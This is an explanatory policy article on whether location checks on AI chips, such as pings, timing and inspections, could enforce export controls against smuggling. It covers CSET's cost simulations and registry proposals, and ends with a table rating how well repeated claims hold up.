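CSET rated inventory tools poorly, which matters for Nvidia's software because it began as a way to monitor a customer's inventory. The software's timing component resembles the method CSET prefers, but a location based mainly on telemetry would deserve less trust. Outsiders can't easily tell from Nvidia's announcement how much the software relies on timing and how much on telemetry to determine location.

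To compare the costs of the two methods that passed, inspections and pings, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, so the ranking is unlikely to depend on one favorable assumption. But the researchers had to assume how well each method detects diverted chips, and no field trial has measured this for pings.

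CSET therefore prefers a centralised ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up on its leads. It recommends letting companies start with any method that meets the four criteria, then holding a testing period. Afterwards, BIS could require the best method or keep letting companies choose. This sequence is more cautious than the June 2026 amendment's, which required a study but no field test.

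CSET also wants a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia runs its own, and Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers run them. A chip maker knows its hardware best, but it earns money from the customers it would be checking.

### Does it hold against a determined smuggler?

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen wrote that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received "insufficient attention to date". That fairly describes the public debate, because summaries and campaign pages had left out caveats over the previous two years. Brass and Aarne, however, had already discussed many of the same problems in detail.

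Voltgrid News gives CSET's best-case location accuracy as about 20 miles (32 km), too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart reliably. This matters less for export controls, because an error of 20 miles would seldom put a chip in the wrong country. It even makes the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's "~50 miles" look reasonable where landmarks are close. But the V100 test showed that accuracy can be worse than the best case.

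Resistance to cheating is a bigger problem. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that an attacker with enough resources could fake a permitted location. Tee and Happel similarly doubt stored keys, and skilled attackers would need to test their alternative repeatedly before anyone could rely on it. Scott Best of Rambus, which sells security processors, was confident that authenticated timing could be made to work, but he told Semiconductor Engineering only that a chip could determine "to a limited degree" that it was in North America and not northeast Asia.

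The check may still work, because a method can be vulnerable in principle but too expensive for most smugglers to beat. However, the published evidence does not show how much it would cost to defeat a deployed system, so "proven" is still too strong a word for this part of the claim.

### Would it improve enforcement?

CSET concluded that chip tracking would help by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that the exact amount is "unknowable". This is a more modest benefit than the "reliable verification" that FDD Action promised Congress.

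Another limitation, which the earlier campaign material did not mention, is that the check works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald therefore warn that it would miss diversion during shipping and storage. Transformer reported that smuggling typically happens in transit. A chip that disappeared on the way to Malaysia would never respond to a ping, and the missing response would be suspicious only if somebody knew when and where the chip was supposed to come online.

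A record of chips may therefore matter as much as the pings. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after resale, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry. The Chip Security Act as introduced left such a record optional, but it is essential if the check is to catch chips that vanish before anyone installs them.

A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could remotely use a chip rented in a permitted country, and the chip would still pass the check. Nvidia has separately said that it will apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide.

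Inspections would cover some of these gaps, but inspectors can be deceived. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors looked at dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of company representatives against those the company sent beforehand, and to test that the equipment works. They would use pings as a continuous first check, video for regular confirmation, and visits for high-risk exports or anomalies. BIS would still need enough staff to act on the results, and they doubt that even the budget requested for 2027 would fully meet the agency's needs.

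### Which claims hold up?

| Repeated claim | Standing in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips can take part in a ping-based check | Supported | H100 demonstration and Nvidia's software |
| Smugglers move AI chips on a large scale | Supported, but the total is uncertain | Prosecutions and later estimates |
| Nvidia can add location checks by updating its software | Supported for its newer chips | Older generations are not yet covered |
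| Timing can show which country a chip is in | Supported where landmarks are close | Tests by Alpay and Alpay |
| The system would cost under $1,000,000 | Too low, but the check is still cheap | Servers alone may cost $2.5 million or more a year |
| Developers can prove how they trained a model | Supported only for small models and partial proofs | No complete system for the largest models |
| Location checks withstand determined smugglers | Untested | No published trial against an owner who cheats |
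| Location checks would reduce smuggling | Untested, but plausible | CSET relied on simulations |

Nvidia's own product has also undercut the industry's suggestion that tracking was "potentially infeasible", at least for the basic check.

The false-alarm rate would be the easiest unknown to measure, because Nvidia's software already runs on more than 100,000 chips. The company or an outside auditor could take chips whose locations inspectors have confirmed and publish how often timing alone fails to clear them in each country. Chips in the same data centre share a network connection, so the precision of the estimate would depend more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. A random sample of 100 sites would give the failure rate to within about ten percentage points, enough to tell whether failures are occasional or close to the 50% of honest owners that Brass and Aarne fear might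 fail. Measuring resistance to smugglers would take longer, since BIS or the chip makers would have to pay skilled outsiders to attack the system, as CNAS recommended in January 2024.
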